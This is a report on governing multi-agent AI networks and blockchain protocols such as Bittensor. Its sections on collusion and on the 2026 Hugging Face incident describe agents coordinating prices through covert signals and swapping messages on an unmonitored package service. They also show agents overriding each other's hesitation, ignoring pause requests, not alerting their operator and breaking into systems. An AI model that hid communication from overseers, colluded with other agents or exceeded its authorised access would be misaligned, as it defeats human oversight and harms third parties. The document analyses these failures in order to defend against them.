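The best evidence from a real market is a study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, of older pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. After stations adopted them, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. For agents that use language models, Reid and colleagues cite only simulations.

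Agents might also hide messages in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. In one experiment, GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed simple signals of the kind this would require, but these were still some way short of a secret price agreement.

Collusion is unusual among these failures because the agents' owners profit from it, so they have little reason to look for it. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace require sellers to monitor their agents and that it watch for prices that move together. But prices can move together without collusion, as when petrol stations all raise prices because oil gets more expensive, so the marketplace would also need to know something about sellers' costs.

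Having many owners doesn't protect a network if their agents reason alike. Ten rival shops that use the same model may all conclude that undercutting each other is unprofitable, but an outsider who counts the shops will think the market is competitive.

### Capture of shared infrastructure

A few agents can gain lasting influence over the registries, reputation scores and tools that others depend on, without changing any formal rule. An agent with a good reputation gets more work, which earns it more good reports and so still more work, even if a newcomer would do the job better.

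Money can have the same effect. Suppose two agents start with equal funds, and one earns 10% a month on what it has while the other earns 8%. After five years, the first has three times as much as the second. If the first agent also spends some of its money on computing power that makes it a better negotiator, the gap in their earnings will widen further.

The evidence for this is much thinner than for collusion. Stronger models did get better deals in the bargaining experiments and in Anthropic's office marketplace, but those were separate trades, and the winners could not reinvest their gains. Reid and colleagues write that capture of this kind has a theoretical basis but that nobody has yet observed it at scale.

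Proposed remedies include capping, taxing or resetting what the leading agents have accumulated. A registry can apply these to reputation scores because it keeps them, but it has little control over money or computing power that agents hold elsewhere.

### A group that could do more than its members

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well several released and unreleased models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents had separate tasks, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. Some that got stuck left notes in an internal service that stores software packages. Others found the notes, and the agents began using the service to exchange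 messages.

Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the research organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them later took part in the attack. They divided the work, with some looking for security flaws, some for login details, and others coordinating. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board was running short of computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more, so the group's knowledge could outlast its individual members.

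The agents also overrode each other's caution. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

Both OpenAI and Redwood Research concluded that the group did things its members could not have done alone. This is much stronger evidence than the laboratory studies in which agents settled on a shared name or took complementary roles. The agents were in a test, but they broke into a real company's servers.

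It is harder to say how much of this came from cooperation and how much from computing power. One agent with the combined budget of 1,200 agents might have found the same flaws. The distinction matters less for safety than in a contest between teams and single models, because a limit on each agent's budget does not limit the group if agents can pool their work.

The group was not a decentralised network, since OpenAI owned all the agents and one unreleased model did most of the damage. Agents with different owners might have found it harder to cooperate. Even with a single owner, these agents interfered with each other and sometimes ignored requests to pause. The full story may also differ from this account, because the outside investigation covered only a small part of the episode and relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence.

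The agents also gained administrator control of the package service and later of a research computing cluster. This was literal capture of infrastructure, though they achieved it by breaking in rather than by slowly building up an advantage, and OpenAI regained control.

### Four layers of defence

Seven months before the attack, Tomašev and colleagues set out a four-layer plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* for preventing failures like these. They take seriously the possibility that AGI will first emerge from a patchwork of agents, so they want to govern how agents interact as well as how each one behaves.

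Market design covers the terms on which agents deal with one another. Each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and gets access only to the tools and information that role requires. It puts down a deposit before taking on risky work and loses the deposit if it behaves maliciously. Fees make agents pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay more if 95% of the text repeated existing entries, because clutter makes the database harder for everyone to search.

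Before joining the network, each agent must show that it resists manipulation and that an authorised overseer can stop it. An agent may have handed parts of its job to others before it is stopped, so the system also has to track and stop the delegated work.

Monitoring and oversight deal with problems that the rule-makers didn't anticipate. Software monitors the network for signs of trouble, independent human overseers can step in, and testers regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the warning thresholds secret and change them often, because agents could otherwise stay just below them.

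Regulation could make a group of agents liable as a single entity, as a company is, when many of them contribute to a harm. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents, and competition rules could stop one group from accumulating too much computing power.

Tomašev and colleagues admit that checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win business from careful ones. They hope customers will pay extra for certified agents. But collusion and cascades mostly hurt people other than the customer, so the customer has little reason to pay to prevent them.

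The plan relies on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of problems, only one problem in 10,000 gets past them all. But if a single cause disables every layer 2% of the time, the system misses about 2% of problems, 200 times as many. False identities, for example, could weaken several layers together, because deposits, access controls, monitoring and liability all depend on knowing who owns each agent.

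### Sandbox economies

The market in this plan is a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues introduced the idea in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside and outside them affect each other.

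A fully insulated sandbox would keep a crash among agents from harming anyone else, but it would also prevent the agents from doing useful work, such as booking a hotel or selling a report. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a sandbox with a few controlled openings. Agents would reach outside data through approved channels, and a person would check consequential actions, such as large payments, before they took effect. A separate currency for agents could add some insulation if exchanges controlled its conversion into ordinary money.

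In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading contributed to a sudden fall that temporarily wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Agents that shop for insurance or electricity could cause similar swings if they all reacted to the same price cut within seconds.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. The version for agents has several levels. A sudden rise in transactions might first trigger higher fees or a speed limit for the agents involved, and in the worst case a pause on all non-essential activity. The system would restart only after overseers had worked out what went wrong.

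OpenAI's experience supports that last condition. In early July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. The company closed a security hole and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Another team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the managers in charge didn't know how important the board was. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

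Tomašev and colleagues would also map which agents influence which. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 agents begin to send most of their messages to each other, gain computing power and solve problems they couldn't solve before. Overseers could use the map to spot and examine this cluster even if every member looked ordinary. They would also have to track agents that copy themselves or act through others, because a cluster could otherwise seem to disappear whenever its members changed names.

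A map of the messages between agents can include only the channels that overseers know about. OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store that nobody had designed for conversation, so a map of authorised messages would have shown them working alone. This weakens the argument that networks are easier to govern because their interactions are visible, since people can see those interactions only if agents stay on the channels being watched.

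### Who could stop a harmful network

This plan needs somebody to carry it out, but an open network has no one who can put all its agents in a sandbox or make them wait for human approval. According to Tomašev and colleagues, permeability results from many people's choices, and no single party controls it. If one company insulates its agents and its competitors don't, that company loses business and the economy stays almost as exposed as before.

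Human approval is also hard to scale, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need 29 working weeks to review them all. Overseers can use AI to sort the messages, but they would be depending on tools that missed evidence in this case.

Reid and colleagues find that the infrastructure for monitoring the entire population of agents in an open network does not currently exist, because no platform sits between the participants. Organisations could pool what they each see, but the methods are at an early stage and nobody has settled who would run such a system.

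OpenAI was in a far better position, since it owned the agents and the computers. Even so, it began stopping the test runs only eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and 68 days after the first note on the message board. It then locked away the main model. A single operator can also impose a circuit breaker. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if nobody resolves it.

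On the open web, even finding the operator can be difficult. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes an earlier episode in which a group of OpenAI's agents took over a public wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI then counted 18 more sites that the agents had used, according to a story carried by Euronext. Volunteers could read the messages on newly discovered sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they couldn't trace most of the sites to any company.

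Several parties could each stop part of a harmful network. A model provider can cut off every agent that uses its model, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5, but it cannot cut off agents that run on open-weight models. A registry can remove a dangerous tool. Cloud companies can refuse to supply computing power and payment services can refuse to transfer money, though an agent that runs on a private laptop and is paid in digital tokens may need neither. Governments can give orders to firms within their borders.

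Many networks are less decentralised than they look because they depend on a few companies, and this dependence therefore also makes it possible to stop them. If supporters of decentralisation remove it, they will also remove the most practical way to stop a network in an emergency. Keeping the dependence also has a drawback, since Anthropic's shutdown cut off harmless users along with everyone else.

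Stopping a large network would probably require several of these companies to act within hours. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the companies together to plan for this. It is also unclear whether the law would protect a company that halted a shared service thousands of innocent customers were using.

### What owners can do on their own

Individual owners can still limit the damage. Reid and colleagues advise them to treat whatever a tool returns as information, never as instructions, and to cap how often an agent acts and how much it spends. Tool makers can sign their releases so that an agent can check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature does not protect against a harmful update from the publisher itself.

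Spending caps protect each owner better than they protect the network. If 1,000 compromised agents each have a daily cap of $500, the network can still lose $500,000 in a day.

Against cascades, however, voluntary safeguards could work without everyone adopting them. In the simple spread model, an outbreak stops growing once the share of fully protected agents reaches

1 − 1/R

If R is 1.5, one third of the agents need protection. If half are protected, R falls to 0.75, which gives the expected total of four cases. If R is 3, two thirds need protection. The formula assumes that protected agents are spread evenly through the network and that the protection always works. It would make sense to protect the hubs first, since one unprotected hub can undo the precautions of many small owners. A warning like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested costs almost nothing to add, so owners might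 well adopt it without being forced to. They are much less likely to volunteer for checks on collusion, because effective checks would cost them money.

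## Who can change a network's rules

An owner can limit what its agent spends, but somebody else decides how the network pays its members, what a new identity costs and who can remove a dangerous tool.

### Keys, code, money and votes

The holders of a blockchain network's upgrade keys have the most direct power over it, because they can replace the software that applies every other rule. The developers who control the code repository decide which changes the keyholders can sign. Large token holders may have votes in proportion to their stake. An organisation that pays the engineers and runs the servers can delay a change by not paying for it. Ordinary members can leave, or copy the software and start a new network without the people they object to.

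A network's written rules often cover only some of these powers. Suppose the rules give 1,000 members a vote on every upgrade, but one company employs all the engineers who understand the code. The members can reject an upgrade, but they depend on the company to write any upgrade they want. Formal power can also be greater than actual power. Three keyholders may be free to refuse any upgrade but in practice sign whatever a respected founder sends them.

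Networks also differ in how changes take effect after a decision. Votes in Zcash, a digital currency, only measure support. A change takes effect when participants choose to adopt the new software, according to Shielded Labs' *NU7.1 poll*. Bittensor delivers approved upgrades through the blockchain itself, so the people who run its nodes usually don't have to install anything, but they get the upgrade even if they dislike it.

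### Bittensor's keyholders

Three developers, known as the Triumvirate, hold the keys that control Bittensor's upgrades, and any two of them can approve an upgrade. The Opentensor Foundation appointed them, and Bittensor describes them as stewards who have held their keys since early in the network's history.

By August 2026, an upgrade also needed a signature from the repository's automated build system, according to Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)*. Anyone can build the software from the public code and check that it matches, byte for byte, what the keyholders are about to sign. That would catch a person who secretly swapped in different code, but it doesn't help a member who has read the published change and thinks it is a bad idea. It is hard to tell who runs the build system because the Rao Foundation, which holds the code on GitHub, lists no public members there.

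Bittensor's code moved twice in 2026. On 2 April, Opentensor handed nine repositories, including the main developer toolkit, to a new organisation called Latent 11, according to *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), an article from BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure. No second team maintained an alternative version, whereas Ethereum has at least five, so the handover was less of a step towards decentralisation than it looked. By July, the toolkit and the blockchain's code were together in the Rao Foundation's repository.

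Opentensor also had power over the network at the start of the year because it directly controlled the production of new blocks and paid millions of dollars a year for infrastructure and development. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, he reasoned that Bittensor could not claim to be unstoppable while a small group controlled the chain. Steeves planned to spread the nodes among several organisations within six months, but no such change appears in Bittensor's summaries of its releases up to November.

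### Seventeen objections in two days

Bittensor's developers have designed a replacement with more voters. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change, and at least two of the Triumvirate's three members must approve it within seven days. An approved change then goes to two councils of 16 seats each. One represents the wallets with the most stake, and the other represents the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. They can cancel the change or speed it up, but if they do neither, it takes effect.

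The balance of power has shifted from one version of the design to the next:

| | December 2024 | February 2026 draft | August 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The Triumvirate | Approved accounts, mostly the foundation's | Up to 20 appointed proposers |
| Who must approve | Majority of a Senate of large validators | Two of the Triumvirate | Two of the Triumvirate |
| Who can cancel | The Senate, by not approving | A majority of either council | 51% of both councils combined |
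| If reviewers do nothing | The change fails | The change takes effect | The change takes effect |
| Who replaces the Triumvirate | Not specified | Each council can replace one member every six months | The same process as for any other change |

The developers have since removed the Senate from the software. The 2024 rules required a majority in favour of a change, but the new plan would let a change pass unless a majority opposes it.

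The size of that majority depends on whether the 51% is a share of the votes cast or of all the people entitled to vote. The documentation doesn't spell this out, but the code does. Bittensor's software records the list of eligible voters when a review opens and uses that list as the denominator. The vote-counting module, which the developer l0r1s describes in *pallet-signed-voting extracted from governance umbrella PR* (2026), also reports abstentions as a share of the total. With 32 reviewers, cancelling a change therefore takes

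0.51 × 32 = 16.32

or 17 votes. Reviewers who don't vote count in favour of the change, in effect. If ten are on holiday, 17 of the other 22 must object, which is 77%. All 16 subnet owners acting together would be one vote short. Under the February draft, nine of them could have cancelled a change on their own.

The number falls if some people qualify for both councils, because they get only one vote. With 24 different reviewers, 13 could cancel.

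The reviewers also have only 24 hours, extended to at most two days as objections come in. In that time, 17 people have to notice a technical proposal, understand it and vote against it. A plain-language guide for Bittensor users lists their failure to do so under the heading "Apathy".

Removing a member of the Triumvirate would be harder still. One of the appointed proposers would have to suggest it, and two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to agree. Two members who support each other could therefore stay indefinitely, unless the developers restore the councils' power to replace them.

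The councils are also vulnerable to a version of the Sybil attack, because the plan counts wallets, not people. Someone with enough tokens to fill two of the top 16 places could split the tokens between two wallets and take two seats. Wallets become eligible only after about 30 days, which delays this but doesn't prevent it.

### What Bittensor had deployed by December 2026

No release that Bittensor had listed by mid-November 2026 ran the new system. Developers merged its code into a development version on 9 June, and a draft of Bittensor's documentation said it would be live on 24 June. But the 3 August version of the documentation says it had not reached the main network. Upgrades in late August still needed the Triumvirate's signatures. As far as the public record shows, the three keys still controlled the protocol at the start of December.

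This was later than Bittensor's leaders had suggested. In February Steeves expected the new governance before the end of 2026, and in May he promised it for the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The delay may be sensible, because a flaw in this software could let an attacker rewrite everything else. Even after launch, the councils will add no check until they have members, and each needs 16 eligible wallets before it can fill its seats.

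### Covenant AI leaves

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the most prominent builder on Bittensor, tested how much control the network's founder still had. The company had trained Covenant-72B and ran three subnets. On 9 April its own founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie", and called its three-key arrangement "decentralization theatre".

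The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he liked. Dare also said that Steeves had suspended rewards to Covenant's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own channels and retired infrastructure that its subnets used. He had also, according to Dare, sold tokens in large, visible amounts during disputes to put pressure on the company.

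Steeves answered the next day, in posts covered by The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend rewards. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves considered honest criticism, but said he had restored that ability and never removed Dare's role as moderator. He wasn't sure what the charge about infrastructure meant.

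Both men could be partly right about the rewards. At the time, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much money flowed into or out of its token. Selling the token reduced the subnet's rewards, and a large holder could reduce them a lot without using an upgrade key. This is compatible with Steeves's statement that he had no privilege beyond that of other TAO holders, but most of them had far less to sell. In the statements The Block quoted, neither side said how far the rewards had fallen.

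Steeves did not respond to the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. According to the crypto news site BSCN, the website Tao Papers claimed on 10 April that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure under his control, which he disputed. Even if the number is right, it shows who prepared the upgrades but not who approved them. Knowing how often the other keyholders had refused to sign would be more revealing.

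In a June essay, Steeves acknowledged that a small leadership group still steered the protocol's development. According to the news aggregator ZippFeed, he said that ownership of tokens and subnets was already widely spread but the power to change the protocol was not. His account is close to what Dare had alleged about the structure, though it doesn't settle whether Steeves used his position to punish Covenant.

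TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement. It recovered to $294, then slipped to about $262, 22% below where it had started. The fall could have had causes other than concern about Bittensor's governance. BlockEden.xyz reports that Covenant sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, as it left, and a sale that size can push down the price by itself. Investors also had reason to sell if they thought the network had lost its best team, whoever was to blame.

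Some users were angrier with Covenant, which had left Bittensor without warning its own community. People who had bought the tokens of Covenant's subnets had no more say in the decision to leave than Covenant had in Bittensor's upgrades.

### Taking over a subnet with locked tokens

Within hours of the announcement, Steeves wrote that Bittensor would invent "lock-based subnet ownership". The resulting rule, called conviction, lets people challenge a subnet's owner by locking up the subnet's tokens for a long time. Steeves argued that investors would then see well in advance if an owner was preparing to leave. He said the dispute with Covenant triggered the change but that the design was not a reaction to it.

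Token locking began in May with takeovers disabled, and the takeover rule took effect in July. Arbos explains in *The V431 Upgrade* (2026) that a subnet could be challenged after a year, once the combined conviction of everyone who had locked its tokens exceeded 10% of the tokens in existence. Ownership and the owner's share of rewards then passed to the key with the most conviction.

If a challenger permanently locks m tokens, their conviction after t days is about

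m(1 − e^(−t/43))

This gives 63% of m after 43 days and 86% after 86 days, and it never quite reaches 100%. Tokens locked to the owner's key count in full immediately.

Suppose a subnet has a million tokens and its owner has locked 90,000. A challenger who locks 200,000 passes the owner after about 26 days. By then the two locks together count for 180,000, which is more than the 100,000 that the July rule required. Half of that total came from the owner's lock, so an owner who locked tokens in self-defence helped the challenger reach the threshold.

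In August Bittensor stopped counting tokens that the protocol held or that had been destroyed, since nobody could use them to support a challenger. This made the count more accurate, but it also lowered the takeover threshold, which was 10% of the count, and so unintentionally made takeovers easier. A second August upgrade, described in Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), raised the threshold to 18% and required one key to reach it alone. In the example, the challenger would now need 180,000 conviction, which takes about 99 days. The owner could end the attempt at any point by locking another 110,000 tokens.

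Bittensor estimated what a takeover would cost on each of the 88 subnets that were old enough:

| Rule | Median cost | Subnets that cost under 1,000 TAO |
|---|---|---|
| July: 10% of all tokens, counting everyone's locks | 2,182 TAO | 13 |
| August, after the change in counting | 1,765 TAO | 23 |
| August, after the correction: 18% on one key | 3,915 TAO | 5 |

At the April price of $262, the median cost rose from about $460,000 to just over $1 million. On 21 subnets, nobody could buy enough tokens from the pool at any price. Bittensor chose 18% to match owners' share of rewards, but the match ended in October, when owners gained the right to set their own share at up to 33%.

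When Bittensor published these figures, the owner's key had the most conviction on each of the 88 subnets. No challenger was close to winning, so there is no real takeover to learn from.

Critics expected the rule to drive away founders. In a debate covered by TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday's Novelty Search*, a participant called Striker argued that founders who had already given up much of their income to investors should not have to lock tokens to keep their own project. Striker also thought that if Bittensor introduces short selling, owners could get around the rule by betting against the tokens they lock. They would then appear committed while having little to lose.

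Steeves responded to fears of hostile takeovers by arguing that a raider would gain very little. Investors and miners can lock their tokens in support of the existing owner, and validators can refuse to work with a new one, who would then have "a key but not a functioning mechanism", in the words of TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*. These defences can protect a bad owner as well as a good one, because validators may prefer the owner they know.

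Conviction doesn't address Dare's main complaint, which was about control of the protocol rather than of subnets. The rule changed three times in two months without a binding vote. The keyholders can also change how fast conviction builds up, so a challenger halfway through a takeover depends on them not to do so.

### Leaving and copying

Covenant could leave Bittensor because its team, training methods and published model all worked without it. Leaving was much harder for people who held its subnets' tokens.

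Six months earlier, the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol had left a different alliance, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Its fellow members were Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, and in 2024 the members had agreed to merge their tokens into one, FET. On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation announced that it had withdrawn its directors and its membership with immediate effect. In its statement, the foundation described the alliance as a voluntary association and reported that holders had converted about 81% of Ocean's tokens into FET, while more than 37,000 holders still had 270 million of the old ones.

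Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of converting 661 million tokens intended for its community into about 286 million FET and moving many of them to exchanges. Ocean rejected the accusations. The two sides disagreed about who was entitled to the tokens, and the alliance had no body whose ruling both would accept.

Ocean's foundation could resign in a day, but people who had already swapped their Ocean tokens would have had to buy them back on the market to follow it. In both cases an organisation could leave far more easily than its investors could, so its freedom to leave did little to protect them.

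A dissatisfied group can also copy the whole network, which developers call forking. The best-known example involves Steem, the blockchain behind the blogging platform Steemit. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that ran Steemit, along with its large stake in Steem tokens. Several exchanges then used their customers' deposited tokens to help vote out the people who ran the blockchain. The losing side copied the software and the ledger, left out that stake, and launched the copy as Hive less than three weeks later.

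Steem's posts and balances were public data, so the copy worked from the first day. A copy of Bittensor would start with the same software and balances, but it would have no miners until some moved their machines to it, which they would do only if they expected the new token to be worth something. The threat of a fork is therefore a weaker check on a network whose value comes from computing power that somebody has to keep paying for.

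### Who votes when tokens are votes

Hive's founders lost the original vote because tokens carried votes and exchanges held a great many of them. Bittensor could face the same problem if it adopts token voting. TAO Daily's *The Joint Analysis That Could Reshape Conviction Before Its Next Layer Ships* puts the share of TAO held by exchanges and custodians at around 25%.

Studies of other blockchain organisations have found that a few holders usually have most of the votes. In 2022 the analytics company Chainalysis looked at ten large ones and found that less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. In 2023 Barbereau and colleagues found that voting rights in blockchain-based financial services were highly concentrated and seldom used. Bittensor's stake is similarly concentrated.

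Low turnout can be rational, because a person with 0.01% of the votes will almost never change the result and so has little reason to spend an evening reading code. They may give their vote to somebody else, but in many networks that person also earns them a return on their tokens. A commenter on l0r1s's *Governance V1* (2025), the first draft of Bittensor's new system, pointed out that people choose a validator for its yield and so give political power to whoever charges least. The commenter suggested letting people pick one validator to manage their stake and a different person to vote for them. Solana, another blockchain, has a simpler remedy. Its *svmgov* lets people who have delegated their tokens to a validator override that validator's vote.

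When few token holders vote, the result depends largely on whether changes pass or fail by default. Nearly every change fails if it needs the support of half of all tokens, while nearly every change passes under Bittensor's plan. The people who write the rules choose the default, and either choice favours one outcome.

People who file proposals may also choose who gets to vote on them. In Cardano, another blockchain, a package of changes that included a lower minimum fee expired in September 2026 after winning support from only 34.5% of the stake held by pools, the operators who run the network. According to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review*, a member then refiled the fee cut on its own, as a type of proposal that pools cannot vote on. This may have been legitimate, but it meant that the pools' earlier reluctance no longer counted.

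### Other ways to share out votes

Giving each person one vote would end the advantage of wealth, provided the network could tell people apart, which requires proof of personhood or something like it. Equal votes also give a hospital administrator whose patients depend on the network the same weight as somebody who joined yesterday for a free token.

Quadratic voting is a compromise between counting people and counting money. Casting v votes on one question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Someone who cares strongly can cast more votes, but each extra vote costs more than the last. In the earlier example, a hospital opposed an open data rule that a laboratory and a drug company supported, and each had 100 credits. If the hospital spends all its credits, it gets ten votes. The other two can beat it with 11 votes by casting five for 25 credits and six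 for 36, a total of 61. In an ordinary auction, they would have to spend 101. Quadratic voting therefore gives an intense minority more say than majority rule does, but less than an auction with equal budgets.

If votes cost tokens, the rule also reduces the power of the rich. Somebody with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and somebody with 100 tokens gets ten, so a hundred times the wealth buys only ten times the votes. But the rich person can divide the 10,000 tokens among 100 wallets, get ten votes from each and end up with 1,000. In general, W tokens split equally among k wallets give

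k × √(W/k) = √(kW)

votes, which grows with every additional wallet. Under plain token voting, splitting gains nothing. So quadratic voting is fairer than token voting if the network knows who its members are, and easier to cheat if it doesn't. Caps on each wallet's stake have the same weakness.

Other changes work even when the voters are anonymous. The data service Taostats runs unofficial polls for Bittensor in which a person's weight depends on their average holdings over 30 days, so nobody can borrow tokens for an hour just to vote. The commenter on Bittensor's draft proposed requiring both 67% of the stake and a minimum number of separate voters, perhaps 20 to 30, before the network cut off a subnet's rewards. Separate voters are easier to fake than stake, but meeting both conditions would at least take a large holder some effort.

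Rotating councils limit how long anyone stays in power. Base, a blockchain started by the exchange Coinbase, has a security council that must approve and sign upgrades. Base's *Security Council* shows two groups of members whose terms end at different times, so new members always join some experienced ones. Cardano's constitutional committee also has fixed terms, and a 2026 election filled four seats whose terms were about to end.

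Every 60 days, seats on Bittensor's planned councils would go to whoever ranks highest in wealth or token price at the time. If the same 16 wallets are still the richest, their owners would keep their seats. Choosing members at random from a larger group would bring in new people and make them harder to bribe in advance. An earlier idea for Bittensor was to fill the Triumvirate's seats this way. However, some of those chosen won't understand the code, and one person with many wallets is more likely to be picked.

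### Why a young network might keep central control

The strongest practical reason to give control to a few keyholders is that they can act quickly in an emergency. When attackers exploited third-party software around Bittensor, the team could intervene at once because it needed nobody's permission. At present, two keyholders and an automated signature are enough to deploy a repair. Under the planned system, the fastest route would need a proposer, two members of the Triumvirate and 24 of 32 reviewers. Without those 24 votes, the repair would wait at least a day while the proposal was public, and an attacker who read it could learn where the flaw was.

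In his June essay, Steeves also argued for speed more generally. He argued that Bitcoin had to be decentralised from the first day because it challenged the financial system, but AI was still young and had not met the same pressure, so Bittensor could grow first and decentralise by about December 2027. The July and August changes to conviction give his argument some support, because the team found a mistake in its own rule and corrected it within weeks, which a network with slow votes might not have managed.

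The argument was poorly timed, though, because in the same month a US government order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for everyone. Steeves himself had warned in February that central control would become a weakness as governments began to notice Bittensor. The people who benefit from central control also decide when the early period ends, and they have less reason to end it the longer it goes well for them.

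A network could separate emergency powers from ordinary ones. For example, keyholders could pause transfers for three days but not change how the network pays people, and the pause would end unless a wider group renewed it. The commenter on Bittensor's draft proposed something similar for fraudulent subnets, with published evidence, a right of appeal and penalties that expire. In February, Bittensor's developers were still debating how to handle urgent upgrades without bypassing the new safeguards, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. A pause won't be enough for flaws that need new code straight away. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an emergency, and keyholders might treat the departure of a major builder and a 22% fall in the token's price as one.

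## How participation stays open and someone stays responsible

Keyholders, token holders and councils of rich wallet owners all belong to the network they govern. A network also affects people outside it, who need a say in its rules and someone to hold responsible when it harms them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the related problem of how people who depend on a shared resource can govern it without a central ruler or private owner.

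### Ostrom's shared resources

On a common pasture, each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass. If every herder keeps adding cows for this reason, the grass runs out. Ostrom found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, although many economists had concluded that only the state or a private owner could prevent overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that the danger lies in open access, where anyone can take as much as they like, and not in sharing itself. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this distinction to datasets, model weights and computing power. A network that anyone may join can still be a governed commons if everyone must follow rules on use.

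Ostrom and colleagues also ran experiments in which people drew on a shared resource. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agents with different owners, reports that groups in these experiments achieved 37% of the best possible result when they could not communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties.

Larger systems need several layers of rules. Farmers on one canal may decide whose turn it is to take water, while a federation of canals divides the river and a court hears disputes. This is polycentric governance, in which each body has authority over part of the problem and none commands all the others. In an agent network, a registry might decide which tools to list, a payment service whom to serve, and a standards body how agents exchange messages. An agent that one registry excludes can try another, whether or not the exclusion was fair.

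Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting shared resources tend to follow, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists with an AI reading. Take the ten companies whose agents overloaded a data service with a limit of 1,000 requests a day. The principles suit them well, but several fail if the users are anonymous and can copy themselves:

| Principle | Ten known companies | Anonymous agents that can copy themselves |
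|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of ten members | One owner can join as a hundred members |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Heavy users run at night | Works, since software can adjust limits every minute |
| Users help change the rules | One vote per company | Whoever makes the most copies wins |
| Monitors answer to the users | Members check a shared log | Requests are easy to count but hard to trace to an owner |
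| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a fine, then suspension | Offenders return under a new name and get another warning |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A neutral member decides | Software can hold a deposit but cannot collect more than that |
| Governments respect the group's rules | The group forms a cooperative | Somebody identifiable has to register a legal body |
| Nested layers | The group joins a larger federation | Works if each layer can identify the members of the one below |

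Sanctions fail because no penalty can cost an offender more than starting again under a new identity. If a new identity costs $10 and the offender loses $40 of business while rebuilding its reputation, it will abandon its old identity rather than pay a fine of more than $50. A farmer whose only field is beside the canal can't escape a fine this way. Networks therefore have to identify their members or make it expensive to leave.

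*Governance by Design* (2026) compares Ostrom's principles with 16 functions of a society, based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The principles cover eight of these functions but none of the four concerned with maintaining shared values. Villagers can often take such values for granted because they grew up together, but agents can't, and a model upgrade may suddenly change how cooperative an agent is.

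There is little evidence from agents themselves. *AgentCity* notes that in every earlier system it examined, a single owner controlled all the agents, including a replication of Ostrom's work that used only five agents. A single owner can impose rules on all the agents, so those systems did not test the hardest part of the problem.

### The internet's separate authorities

The internet is the best-known example of polycentric governance on a global scale. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for stronger controls on advanced AI and suggested exploring a new international institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) agrees that controls should be stronger but would rather connect many smaller centres of expertise.

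Komaitis points out that no single body runs the internet. The IETF writes technical standards, five regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that computers use, and ICANN coordinates names such as those ending in ".org". These bodies developed as problems arose. After a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a centre to coordinate responses to such incidents. Other countries and industries created their own teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them.

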